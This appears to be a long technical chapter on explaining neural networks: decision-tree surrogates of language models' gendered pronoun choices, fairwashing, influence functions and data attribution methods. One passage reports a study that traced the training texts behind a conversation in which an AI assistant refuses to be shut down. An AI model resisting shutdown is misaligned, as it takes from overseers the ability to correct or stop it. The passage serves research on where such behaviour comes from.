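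The tree in this setup only has to reproduce one choice between two words in one kind of sentence, not imitate a whole language model. Building it requires only the model's answers.

Their algorithm, TREPAC, builds the tree as follows:

1. Choose the largest permitted number of tests, n, and the number of errors to tolerate, k. Calculate the required number of sentences, m, from the theorem below.
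2. Draw m random sentences and record the model's pronoun for each.
3. Put a single leaf in a queue.
4. Take the next leaf from the queue and replace it with the test that best separates "he" from "she" among the sentences that reach it.
5. Add each of the two new leaves to the queue if it gets more than k/(n + 1) of the sampled sentences wrong.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the queue is empty, the tree has n tests, or it makes at most k errors on the sample.

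Step 4 measures separation by entropy. If a share q of the sentences at a leaf get "he", the entropy is −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q). In base 2, this is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all the answers are the same. If a model answers "she" for every nurse and every fashion designer and "he" for everyone else, the entropy over all 360 sentences is 0.81. A test for "nurse" lowers the average entropy to 0.52, while a test for "Africa" leaves it at 0.81, so TREPAC would choose "nurse".

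Trepan, by contrast, generates new inputs for each leaf as the tree grows. Ozaki and colleagues suggest combining this method with their guarantee, but note that doing so would change the input distribution and require new theory.

### How many sentences are enough?

The theorem belongs to the PAC framework, which stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the tree disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of inputs, and "probably" means that this holds with probability of at least 1 − δ. If H is the set of trees under consideration, the theorem requires m to be at least k/ε and

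m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k,

where |H| is the number of trees in H. Then, with probability of at least 1 − δ, every tree in H that makes at most k errors on the m sampled inputs has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε.

Ozaki and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, and used n^22 as the number of trees with n tests. For three tests and no errors, this gives

m ≥ 5 · ln(3^22 · 0.2 / 0.1) = 5 × 24.86 = 124.3,

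which they round to 124. The idea behind the formula is simple. A tree with a fidelity below 80% passes one random sentence with a probability of less than 0.8, and passes all 124 with a probability of less than 0.8^124. Multiplying this by 3^22, or about 31 billion trees, leaves a chance of about 3% that any bad tree passes, which is well within the permitted 10%.

However, the published proof has two errors. It treats ε^j as at most ε even when j = 0, although ε^j is then 1, and it later replaces m with its smallest permitted value where this makes the requirement too weak. The usual formula for k = 0, ln(|H|/δ)/ε, would give 133 sentences instead of 124. The errors do not matter in this experiment, because calculating the probabilities directly confirms all 16 sample sizes that Ozaki and colleagues used, as long as |H| is right.

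The formula uses n^22 as the number of trees with n tests, which is incorrect. For three tests, this gives about 31 billion trees. Three tests can form five different tree shapes, with 22 choices for each test and two for each of the four leaves, so there are only 5 × 22³ × 2⁴ = 851,840 trees, and the sample was larger than necessary. For 18 tests, the formula gives too few trees, about 4 × 10^27 instead of about 4 × 10^38. Using the full count raises the requirement for k = 0 from 321 sentences to about 450. Many of these trees give identical answers, so the relevant count is lower, but the published calculation doesn't establish how much lower.

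A guarantee was hardly necessary in this case study. Six of the 16 sample sizes are larger than 360, the number of possible sentences, so running the model once on every sentence would have taken fewer queries in those cases. The theorem is more useful when there are too many possible inputs to try, since the required sample size depends on the number of trees and not directly on the number of inputs.

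### Does the language model have to be a tree?

The theorem assumes that the target is in H. Here, that means some tree with at most n tests reproduces the language model's choice of pronoun for all 360 sentences. There is no reason to expect in advance that such a tree exists for a language model.

The guarantee for a tree that passes the check holds without the assumption, because a tree that is wrong on more than 20% of sentences is unlikely to make few errors on a large random sample, whatever kind of function produced the answers. The assumption ensures that at least one tree can pass. Without it, TREPAC may reach its size limit with more than k errors, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for the result.

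When Ozaki and colleagues permitted no errors, the trees needed 18 tests to pass for all four models. When they permitted ten errors, trees with ten tests passed on average. However, the trees for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base averaged 9.1 and 8.2 errors, with standard deviations of about 4, so some of the ten runs for each of these models probably exceeded the limit.

One could satisfy the assumption by making H large enough to express every assignment of pronouns to the 360 sentences. There are 2^360 such assignments, so the usual formula requires about 1,260 random sentences, more than three times as many as exist.

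### What the trees contained

Because there are only 360 sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could also calculate the true fidelity. The figures below are averages over ten runs with up to ten tests, ten permitted errors and 409 sampled sentences.

| Model | Errors on the 409 samples | Errors on all 360 sentences | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 9.1 | 14.5 | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 1.0 | 3.2 | 99.1% |
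| RoBERTa-base | 8.2 | 20.2 | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.2 | 9.8 | 97.3% |

The trees did better on sentences they had learned from. If the draws were uniform, 409 draws would leave out about 115 of the 360 sentences. For RoBERTa-base, the figures imply that the tree was wrong on roughly 10 to 13% of the sentences left out, so its fidelity on new sentences was closer to 88% than to 94%.

Occupation was the most important kind of variable, followed by birth period and place. Among the common rules that Ozaki and colleagues list, "nurse → female" had a frequency of 0.50. The rules that predict "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers had frequencies of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.12. The rules that predict "she" for fashion designers and dancers each had a frequency of 0.02. These results agree with those of Blum and colleagues, who had extracted rules from the same models with a different algorithm.

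Ozaki and colleagues conclude that nurse is the occupation most biased towards women. The frequencies are only indirect evidence for this, since they measure how often a rule appears in the trees, not how strongly a model prefers "she" to "he". A model that gives "she" a probability of 51% for every nurse would produce the same rule as one that gives it 99%.

The 80% fidelity guarantee would also have been too weak to detect such a bias reliably. Each occupation appears in 45 sentences, or 12.5% of the total. If a model answered "she" for nurses and "he" for everyone else, a tree that always predicted "he" would have a fidelity of 87.5% and satisfy the guarantee without showing the nurse bias.

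### What a split establishes

A tree with high fidelity on these sentences is good evidence that the model's pronoun depends on the occupation, because the sentences contain every combination of period, place and occupation. Suppose a tree predicts "she" for all nurses and "he" for all boxers, and mispredicts the model's pronoun in 20 sentences. 45 pairs of sentences differ only in whether the person is a nurse or a boxer. Each mispredicted sentence belongs to at most one pair, so the model's pronoun must change in at least 25 pairs. Records of real people would give weaker evidence, because real nurses and boxers also differ in other ways.

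This conclusion applies only to this type of sentence. The model's pronouns might differ in a news article, or when an earlier sentence gives the person's name.

The tree also doesn't show where the dependence came from. The training texts might mention more female nurses than male ones because most nurses are women, because writers mention male nurses less often than they could, or because whoever collected the texts chose sources with this pattern. All three would produce the same split. Like the marker in the X-ray example, the split gives investigators something specific to look for in the training data, but they need the data or further experiments to find the cause.

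### When a faithful tree hides a bias

The bias in the pronoun study is easy to see because gender is the output. In decisions about loans or bail, gender or ethnicity may be one input among many, and a surrogate can leave it out.

Suppose a network decides on 1,000 loan applications, 100 of them from members of a minority. In both groups, 80% of applicants have a sufficient income. The network approves all 720 of these applicants from the majority, but only 30 of the 80 from the minority. A tree that tests only income is wrong about the other 50, so its fidelity is 95%. The tree approves 80% of each group, while the network approves 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority.

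If a tree disagrees with a network on a share e of cases and the smaller of two groups makes up a share p of the population, the tree can misstate the difference between the groups' approval rates by up to e/p. Here e is 0.05 and p is 0.1, so the error can reach 50 percentage points. This limit rises as the smaller group shrinks, which makes overall fidelity a poorer guide to how the network treats that group.

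A correlated variable can also take the place of the sensitive one. Suppose 48 of the 50 rejected minority applicants live in one district, along with four majority applicants whom the network approves. Nobody else in the district has a sufficient income. A tree that tests income and then rejects anyone from this district disagrees with the network on only six people, so its fidelity is 99.4%. It approves 32% of the minority and 79.6% of the majority, so comparing the groups still reveals the unequal outcomes. But someone who only reads the tree sees a rule about addresses and could easily take it for a judgement about local property prices.

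Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that people can exploit this, a practice they called fairwashing. Using data on income and repeat offending, they found rule lists that agreed closely with an unfair model but appeared considerably fairer. In a 2021 follow-up, they found that such explanations could also remain convincing on cases not used to create them. A company asked to justify its decisions could therefore offer a misleading explanation while truthfully reporting high fidelity.

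Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether such explanations mislead people who know the field. Their participants, who were familiar with bail decisions, saw explanations of a model that used race and gender. They were much more willing to trust the model when its explanation replaced these variables with correlated ones. The explanations had high fidelity, so a fidelity figure would not have shown that the model used race and gender.

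The deception can also be unintentional. An ordinary tree-building program that looks for a small tree with high overall fidelity would quite likely produce the income-only tree in the example, since a test that corrects at most 5% of answers may not justify a larger tree. Balagopalan and colleagues found in 2022 that the fidelity of common explanation methods differed between demographic groups, although nobody had designed those explanations to mislead.

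### Checks that can reveal a hidden bias

The simplest check is to report fidelity separately for each group. The income-only tree has a fidelity of 100% for the majority and 50% for the minority, which shows that the tree is missing something. In 2022, Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed a detection method that relies on such differences between groups. Comparing groups requires enough cases from each. Estimating a fidelity near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 people, so if the group makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample would need about 4,000.

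This check is much less useful for the tree that tests the district. That tree is wrong about two of the 100 minority applicants and four of the 900 others, so its fidelity is 98% for the minority and 99.6% for the majority. Both figures are too high to raise suspicion.

An auditor can expose the substitution by changing the inputs one at a time. If the network receives group membership as an input, the auditor can take a rejected minority applicant with a sufficient income, change only the membership, and run the network again. In the example, the network's answer may change to approval, while the tree's answer stays the same because the address is the same. The auditor can then change only the address and see whether the network's output changes.

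If the network never receives group membership, this test is impossible, and the network may actually be using the district. In that case the tree describes the network accurately, but the reader needs data on who lives in the district to recognise the effect on the minority. Removing the sensitive variable from the records would make that effect harder to discover.

An auditor who has group labels can also compare the network's approval rates for each group without building a tree. In the example, the rates are 80% and 30%. The tree is then useful for finding which variables produce the difference. Building a separate tree for each group helps, because the program can no longer leave out a test by ignoring the smaller group. It also helps if the auditor builds the trees and chooses the test cases, since a company that supplies its own explanation can select a favourable one from many with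 similar fidelity.

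## How is a network's behaviour traced to its training data?

Researchers use provenance records and influence estimates to trace a network's behaviour to its training data. Provenance records can explain why the data contain a pattern, while influence estimates concern what the network learned from the data. For large language models, nobody can check the influence estimates directly, because that would mean retraining the model many times.

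### Records of origin

Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) that every dataset come with a written record in which its creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. For the hypothetical X-rays, the answers about collection could have revealed the problem with the marker before anyone trained the network.

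Many datasets have no such record, or an unreliable one. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit datasets, traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for roughly 70% of them and often listed the wrong one for the others. To establish the licences, the auditors followed each dataset back through the collections it was built from. The languages, topics and sources they recorded on the way help someone looking for the origin of a bias, although the licences themselves have little to do with bias.

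A record describes only the data, so it can't explain why networks trained on the same data sometimes behave differently, as Schaaf and colleagues' hospital readmission networks did.

### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo language models. The data contain several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Within seconds, OLMoTrace marks passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The tool depends on the institute publishing its data, which most developers of leading models don't do.

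A match shows that the model could have learned the passage from that document, but not that the document affected what the model wrote. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, thousands of documents may match, and the model would probably write the same thing if any one of them were removed from its training data. A model can also learn from text that it never repeats. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which concerns how the training data shaped the model.

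Shared words can still be a useful clue to influence. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested this with small language models they had trained. For each sentence a model generated, they selected training examples by several methods, trained the model for one more step on them, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. One method was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

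| Change in the sentence's probability | Random examples | BM25 | Berdoz and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on Wikipedia, 1 example | 1.6% | 159% | 134% |
| Model trained on literary texts, 20 examples | 43% | 104% | 471% |

Word overlap worked well for tracing factual sentences but much less well for style, which a model picks up from many passages with different words. But the test measures what happens when a model sees an example again, so it doesn't rule out that the model would have produced the same sentence without ever seeing that example.

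### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the network, how its behaviour would change if an example were removed from its training data. Hampel developed them for statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z, a measure of how badly a network with weights θ predicts it. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss J(θ) over all n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum θ(ε), the slope is zero in every direction:

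∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table that records how each slope of J changes when each weight changes. We usually care less about the weights than about some behaviour f, such as the log-probability of "she" after a sentence about a nurse. By the chain rule,

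influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*).

The last factor, ∇L, measures how strongly the example pushes on each weight. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the weights. Where the average loss curves steeply, even a small change makes the other predictions much worse, so the weights move little. The first factor, ∇f, measures how much the behaviour changes when each weight moves. Removing the example lowers its weight in the average loss from 1/n to 0, so the predicted change in f is the influence times −1/n.

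The behaviour f can be anything that changes smoothly with the weights. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), for example, studies the activity of a component inside the network.

### A fit with three points

Suppose we fit the model y = wx, which has a single weight w, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) with the loss ½(y − wx)². The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 23/14 ≈ 1.643.

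To estimate how removing the third point changes w, we need the slope of its loss and the Hessian of the average loss. The model predicts 3 × 1.643 = 4.929 for this point, which is 1.071 too low, so the slope is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. The Hessian is 14/3 = 4.667. The influence on w is therefore 3.214/4.667 = 0.689, and multiplying by −1/3 gives a predicted change of −0.230. But the other two points lie on y = x, so without the third point w is 1, and the true change is −0.643.

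| Point removed | Predicted change in w | True change in w | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | +0.046 | +0.049 | 0.07 |
| (2, 2) | +0.184 | +0.257 | 0.29 |
| (3, 6) | −0.230 | −0.643 | 0.64 |

A point's leverage is its share of the total curvature, which here is x² divided by 14. The formula uses the curvature of all three points, although removing the third one reduces the sum of squares from 14 to 5. The remaining points hold the line in place much less firmly than the formula assumes. For this kind of model, dividing the prediction by 1 minus the leverage gives the exact answer: −0.230/(1 − 0.643) = −0.643. (That the leverage of this point equals the size of the true change is a coincidence.)

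In a large training set, a single example usually has very little leverage, but a group can have a lot. If the data contain 100 copies of (3, 6) as well as the other two points, the best weight is 1.994. The formula predicts that removing one copy lowers w by 0.00005, which is nearly exact. The predictions for all 100 copies add up to 0.0055, but removing them all lowers w by 0.994, which is 181 times as much. Biases tend to come from many similar examples, like the 800 films in the X-ray story, so this error matters more here than in most uses of the method. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a small language model learned grammar, lists this problem among its limitations, since influence scores may miss redundant sentences that have a measurable effect only as a group.

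### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10^18 entries, or about 2 million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting a matrix that large is infeasible. Older methods avoid storing it and approximate its effect in repeated steps, but they can need thousands of steps for each behaviour being traced, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

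EK-FAC, short for Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, makes the problem manageable through a series of approximations:

1. Replace the Hessian with a related table, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature, and add a small number λ to its diagonal. The result always has an inverse, even if training stopped early.
2. Ignore all links between weights in different layers, which leaves one separate block per layer.
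3. Split each block into two small tables. For one token, the slope for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢ · sⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and sⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The block contains the average of aᵢ · aₖ · sⱼ · sₗ for every pair of weights. EK-FAC starts by replacing this with the average of aᵢ · aₖ times the average of sⱼ · sₗ, as if inputs and slopes were independent.
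4. Use the two tables to find directions in which the approximate block doesn't mix weights (its eigenvectors). Then measure the average squared gradient along each direction, which corrects some of the error from step 3.

For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has 10^12 entries. The two small tables and the list of corrections have a million entries each. A computer prepares them only once per model. For each new behaviour, it expresses ∇f in the new directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back.

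This still requires computing a gradient for every training example under consideration. For a whole pretraining corpus, the huge collection of text from which a language model first learns, that takes about as much computation as the pretraining itself.

### The first large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image models with 300 million parameters. For most experiments, the researchers searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining data. To save time, they compressed the gradients of many queries and compared each training passage with all of them at once.

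One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared short phrases with the conversation, such as "continue existing", but were about English bishops or Israeli politics. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal talks with the crew that is about to leave it, and the next described a man dying of thirst in a desert. In general, the most influential passages for larger models were related to the query in theme and shared less of its wording.

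Influence was concentrated, but spread over more than a handful of passages. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12 to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 0.1 means one more copy of a passage would raise the probability of the model's answer by about 11%, and higher scores were rare. A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer.

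In their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues included only the parts of the model that process each token separately, and left out attention. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) also left out attention in a test on a tiny model with about 1.6 million weights, and an accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523. The 2023 study also covered only pretraining, so it can't explain what a model learned from fine-tuning, when its developers trained it further on a smaller set of selected examples to act as an assistant.

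### Scale and cost since 2025

Newer methods compute each training example's gradient once, compress it and store it for later queries. With TrackStar, Chang and colleagues applied this approach to a model with 8 billion parameters and searched a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, but searched only its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

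Li and colleagues also checked several methods against retraining on GPT2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They retrained the model on each of many random subsets of the data and compared the results with the sum of the influence scores in each subset. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the two. An LDS of 1 means that the summed scores rank all the results correctly.

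| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGRA, an earlier method with stored gradients | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| Gradients without the Hessian | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Similarity of activations | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |

The scores are close to useless without the Hessian, and even the best correlation is moderate. Part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may come from random variation between training runs, which no method could predict.

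Nobody has repeated this test on the largest models. For Apertus, Li and colleagues instead measured how much the probability of an answer rose after one more training step on the retrieved examples. It rose by 0.39% with examples retrieved by LoRIF, which used 1,335 GiB of storage, and by 0.18% with examples retrieved by LoGRA, which used 1,815 GiB. Li and colleagues leave validation at the scale of pretraining to future work.

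In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) reduced storage much further by keeping only the most informative directions of each gradient and storing one bit per direction. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrinks a gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. Processing an example takes 0.247 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip, so a million examples would take about three days to process and 116 GB to store, plus some large tables that all examples share. Without compression, their gradients would take up 62 million GB.

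Heo and colleagues judged the compressed scores for models of this size by how closely they matched EK-FAC. On GPT-2, the settings that matched EK-FAC better also tended to predict retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 or 0.84 depending on how they measured the match. This is reasonable support for using EK-FAC in place of retraining as the test, but GPT-2 is less than a hundredth of the size. *Influcoder* (2026) is a step further removed from retraining. It trains a small text-processing network as a surrogate for another model's influence rankings, which are themselves estimates.

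Researchers have run retraining tests on somewhat larger models when the training set was small. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, removed the examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned again. It notes that as a training set grows, removing a small part of it has only a marginal effect. Such tests are therefore less sensitive on large training sets, where they are most needed.

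### Fragile estimates and random training

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights. Deep networks have many sets that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that their quality could depend on training settings.

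Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that most of the error came from comparing the estimates with the wrong experiment. With the changes in step 1 of EK-FAC, the formula approximates the result of adjusting the finished network to give one example more or less weight, with a penalty for changing its outputs on the training data or moving its weights far. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this result, called the proximal Bregman response function, and found that EK-FAC matched it much better than gradients without the Hessian did.

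The reply makes the estimates more accurate by changing what they estimate. An investigator of the X-ray network wants to know what it would have learned without hospital A's films, but a finished network that has to stay close to its current outputs may keep using the marker even when those films are removed. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the substitute experiment captures real training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a network. The LDS results are a better answer to Basu and colleagues, because they show that the scores partly predict the results of retraining, at least for small models.

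A second objection, which applies even to a perfect calculation, is that two runs on the same data produce different networks, because training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order. Suppose the probability of "she" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and removing one document lowers it by 0.1 points on average. The difference between a single pair of runs would be almost entirely noise. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 20,000 independent runs with the document and 20,000 without it.

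Mlodozeniec and colleagues responded in 2025 by redefining the target as the change in the whole distribution of results across runs, and argued that influence functions make more sense under this definition. In a similar, small-scale experiment, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a training set of 1,024 and repeated each comparison with 50 pairs of runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

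Conclusions about kinds of text may be more stable than conclusions about single documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three training runs at each of several model sizes, with different starting weights and data orders. The kinds of text that contributed most at each stage were broadly similar across runs, though the details varied.

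### From influential examples to a bias

Even a correct list of influential examples doesn't identify the property that made them influential. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by choosing a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and training one model on all the data and another without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made a difference on these questions, so a good method should find them.

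The results varied widely by property. With the best method for each, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the target construction when it was a phrase like "there are few cars", compared with at most 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. BM25, however, found the reflexives in every case because it only had to match a word like "himself".

Many of the other sentences on the lists were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. These results may well reflect how the model learned, because it could often give the right answer without the sentences that supported a fact. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed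 those sentences, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. But 22% of the top results were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a step in the calculation that favours very short texts.

A list for the rule "nurse → she" could be just as mixed, with sentences about female nurses, women in other caring jobs and hospitals, along with some fragments. An investigator can narrow it by ranking examples according to how much more they favour "she" than "he" in the same sentence. Sindlinger and colleagues found a contrast of this kind essential for reflexives, though it made little difference for facts. The investigator also has to compare the list with the whole corpus. Finding that 30 of the top 100 sentences come from one website is striking if that site supplied 1% of the data, but not if it supplied 30%.

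The investigator then has a hypothesis about the data and still needs to test it with an experiment. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not reliably separate toxic passages from harmless documents that shared common words with the queries or contained a few unusual tokens.

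Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens within documents. Penalising these tokens, about 2% of the total, during training made toxic output 4 to 10 times rarer in models with up to a billion parameters. This is much better evidence of a cause than the original list, although all the models learned from the same corpus, OpenWebText. OpenWebText consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so explaining how the toxic passages got there would have to start with what those users chose to share.

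## Can one explanation give both the decision rule and its origin in the data?

No method described here gives both a decision tree for an existing deep network and tested evidence of which data produced each rule, though several come close. ProtoTree uses patches of training images in its tree's tests but does not show that those images caused the tests. The methods that researchers have checked by retraining explain something other than a tree, such as a measure of unfairness, one component of a language model or a linear rule.

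### Training images inside a tree

In 2021, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert introduced ProtoTree, an image classifier whose tests compare the input with small patches of training images. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of cells and describes each cell by a list of numbers. Each node of the tree holds a list of the same length, called a prototype. The node finds the cell closest to its prototype and sends the image to the right with probability

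p(right) = e^(−distance).

A distance of 0.1 gives a 90% probability of going right, and a distance of 2 gives 14%, so going right means that some part of the image resembles the prototype. The tree combines these probabilities as Frosst and Hinton's soft trees do, and it is trained together with the network.

After training, the method prunes branches whose leaves hardly favour any class. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training image, so the reader can see a real patch, such as a bird's red throat. Following the likelier branch at every node gives a single path with almost no loss of accuracy.

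A single tree classified photographs of 200 bird species with about 82% accuracy. A full tree of depth 9 has 511 tests, but only about 200 remained after pruning. A typical path had about eight tests. Five trees together reached about 87% accuracy, but users must follow five paths for each bird.

The comparison with the patch is a step in the computation, so changing a prototype can change an image's route. The evidence that the test originates in the patch is much weaker. Training adjusts the prototype to all the images, and the method looks for the closest patch only afterwards. Without the image containing that patch, the next-closest patch would probably take its place and the tree would hardly change.

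In the X-ray example, a ProtoTree might well show the corner marker from one of hospital A's films. The reader would then see the rule and a film from the right hospital, which is a good start for an investigation. But removing that film alone would not change the rule. Nauta and colleagues measured accuracy and tree size, but not the effect of removing training images.

The patches can also mislead. A picture of a red throat doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour, the shape or the texture. Because convolutional layers combine neighbouring areas, the numbers for a cell can depend on parts of the image outside the patch. Finally, ProtoTree is a new classifier that explains its own decisions, so it can't explain a network that already exists.

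### Readable descriptions of the responsible data

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, worked in the opposite direction. Their system, Gopher, takes a model that treats two groups unequally and searches for a readable description of the training records responsible. For a set of records S, they define

responsibility of S = (bias of the original model − bias of the model retrained without S) / bias of the original model.

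The bias is usually the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions on test data. If removing S reduces the bias from 20 to 9 percentage points, the responsibility of S is 0.55.

Gopher starts with single conditions, such as "age at least 45", and combines them into longer descriptions. It drops any description that covers too little of the training data (less than 5% in the main experiments) and keeps a combination only if its responsibility is higher than that of each of its parts. Retraining for every candidate would take too long, so Gopher estimates responsibility with a version of influence functions that accounts for links between the records in a group. It ranks the candidates by responsibility divided by the share of the data they cover. Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the model without the records in the top descriptions to measure the true change.

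For a logistic regression that predicts credit risk from German bank records, the top description was "age at least 45 and female". These people made up 5% of the training data, and removing them reduced the bias in favour of older customers by 55.2%. The second description was men of at least 45 who had repaid all their credit on time. They made up 6.25% of the data, and removing them reduced the bias by 35.8%. Most of the older people in these records were labelled "low risk", so the model could learn to favour age from those labels.

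These percentages are consistent with a training set of 800 records, in which 5% is 40 people. That would leave 200 of the data set's 1,000 people for measuring the bias, so a few changed decisions could shift the result noticeably. The retraining also doesn't show that the 40 records contain errors. Removing accurate records of creditworthy older people would weaken the link between age and risk in the same way. Pradhan and colleagues suggest combining Gopher with information on provenance to find out what, if anything, went wrong.

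Gopher was less successful with a small neural network with ten hidden units that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000. The data set has a known defect. It records household income for married people, most of whom are men. Removing everyone who is married, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost all of the network's bias. Gopher's top three descriptions did not include married people, which Pradhan and colleagues attribute to the low score that such a large group receives.

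But the retraining results don't support this explanation. A reduction of almost 100% for 47% of the data gives a score of about 2, while the three descriptions Gopher chose have true scores of 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8. A more likely reason is that Gopher ranks by estimated responsibility, and its estimates for this network were far too low. Retraining confirmed reductions of 6 to 12% for the chosen groups, but the search missed the best-documented cause.

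A Gopher description such as "age at least 45 and female" selects people in the training data. Readers could easily mistake it for a path through a decision tree, but the model doesn't necessarily apply this test when it makes a decision.

The same is true of a method that Pradhan and colleagues used for comparison. They estimated the influence of every training record on the bias and fitted a decision tree to these estimates, so each leaf described a group of records with similar influence. On the German data, the tree had age at its root when one software package trained the logistic regression, and the instalment rate when another did.

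### Tracing one component of a language model

Some components of language models follow a simple rule. An induction head, for example, is an attention component that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* traces such heads to training text by changing the influence calculation so that the behaviour f measures how well the head performs its task, and the calculation covers only the head's own weights.

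The highest-ranked passages were full of repetition. They included XML files, program code, LaTeX documents, tables of coordinates and a meaningless string repeated many times. To test the ranking, the researchers retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads emerge. The top passages made up at most 10% of the data in that period. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear earlier. Doing the same with an equal number of random passages had little effect.

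This is strong evidence of a cause, but the passages mostly changed how fast the heads learned. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training passages. Induction heads therefore don't have a small set of source documents the way the marker rule has hospital A's films. They come from repetition, which occurs throughout the corpus.

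Anyone using the method must also know in advance which component to trace and what it does. Others had already worked out the rule for induction heads, but nobody has such a description for most of a model's behaviour. For two larger models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, the researchers examined the top passages but did not retrain the models.

### Tracing a direction

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a property broader than one particular answer. It represents the property by a direction v in a model's activations and measures the property's strength for an input x as the weighted sum v · a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations. Using this sum as the behaviour f gives an estimate of each training example's influence on the property. Ordinary influence functions start from the wording of a particular answer, so they may favour examples that share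 its vocabulary.

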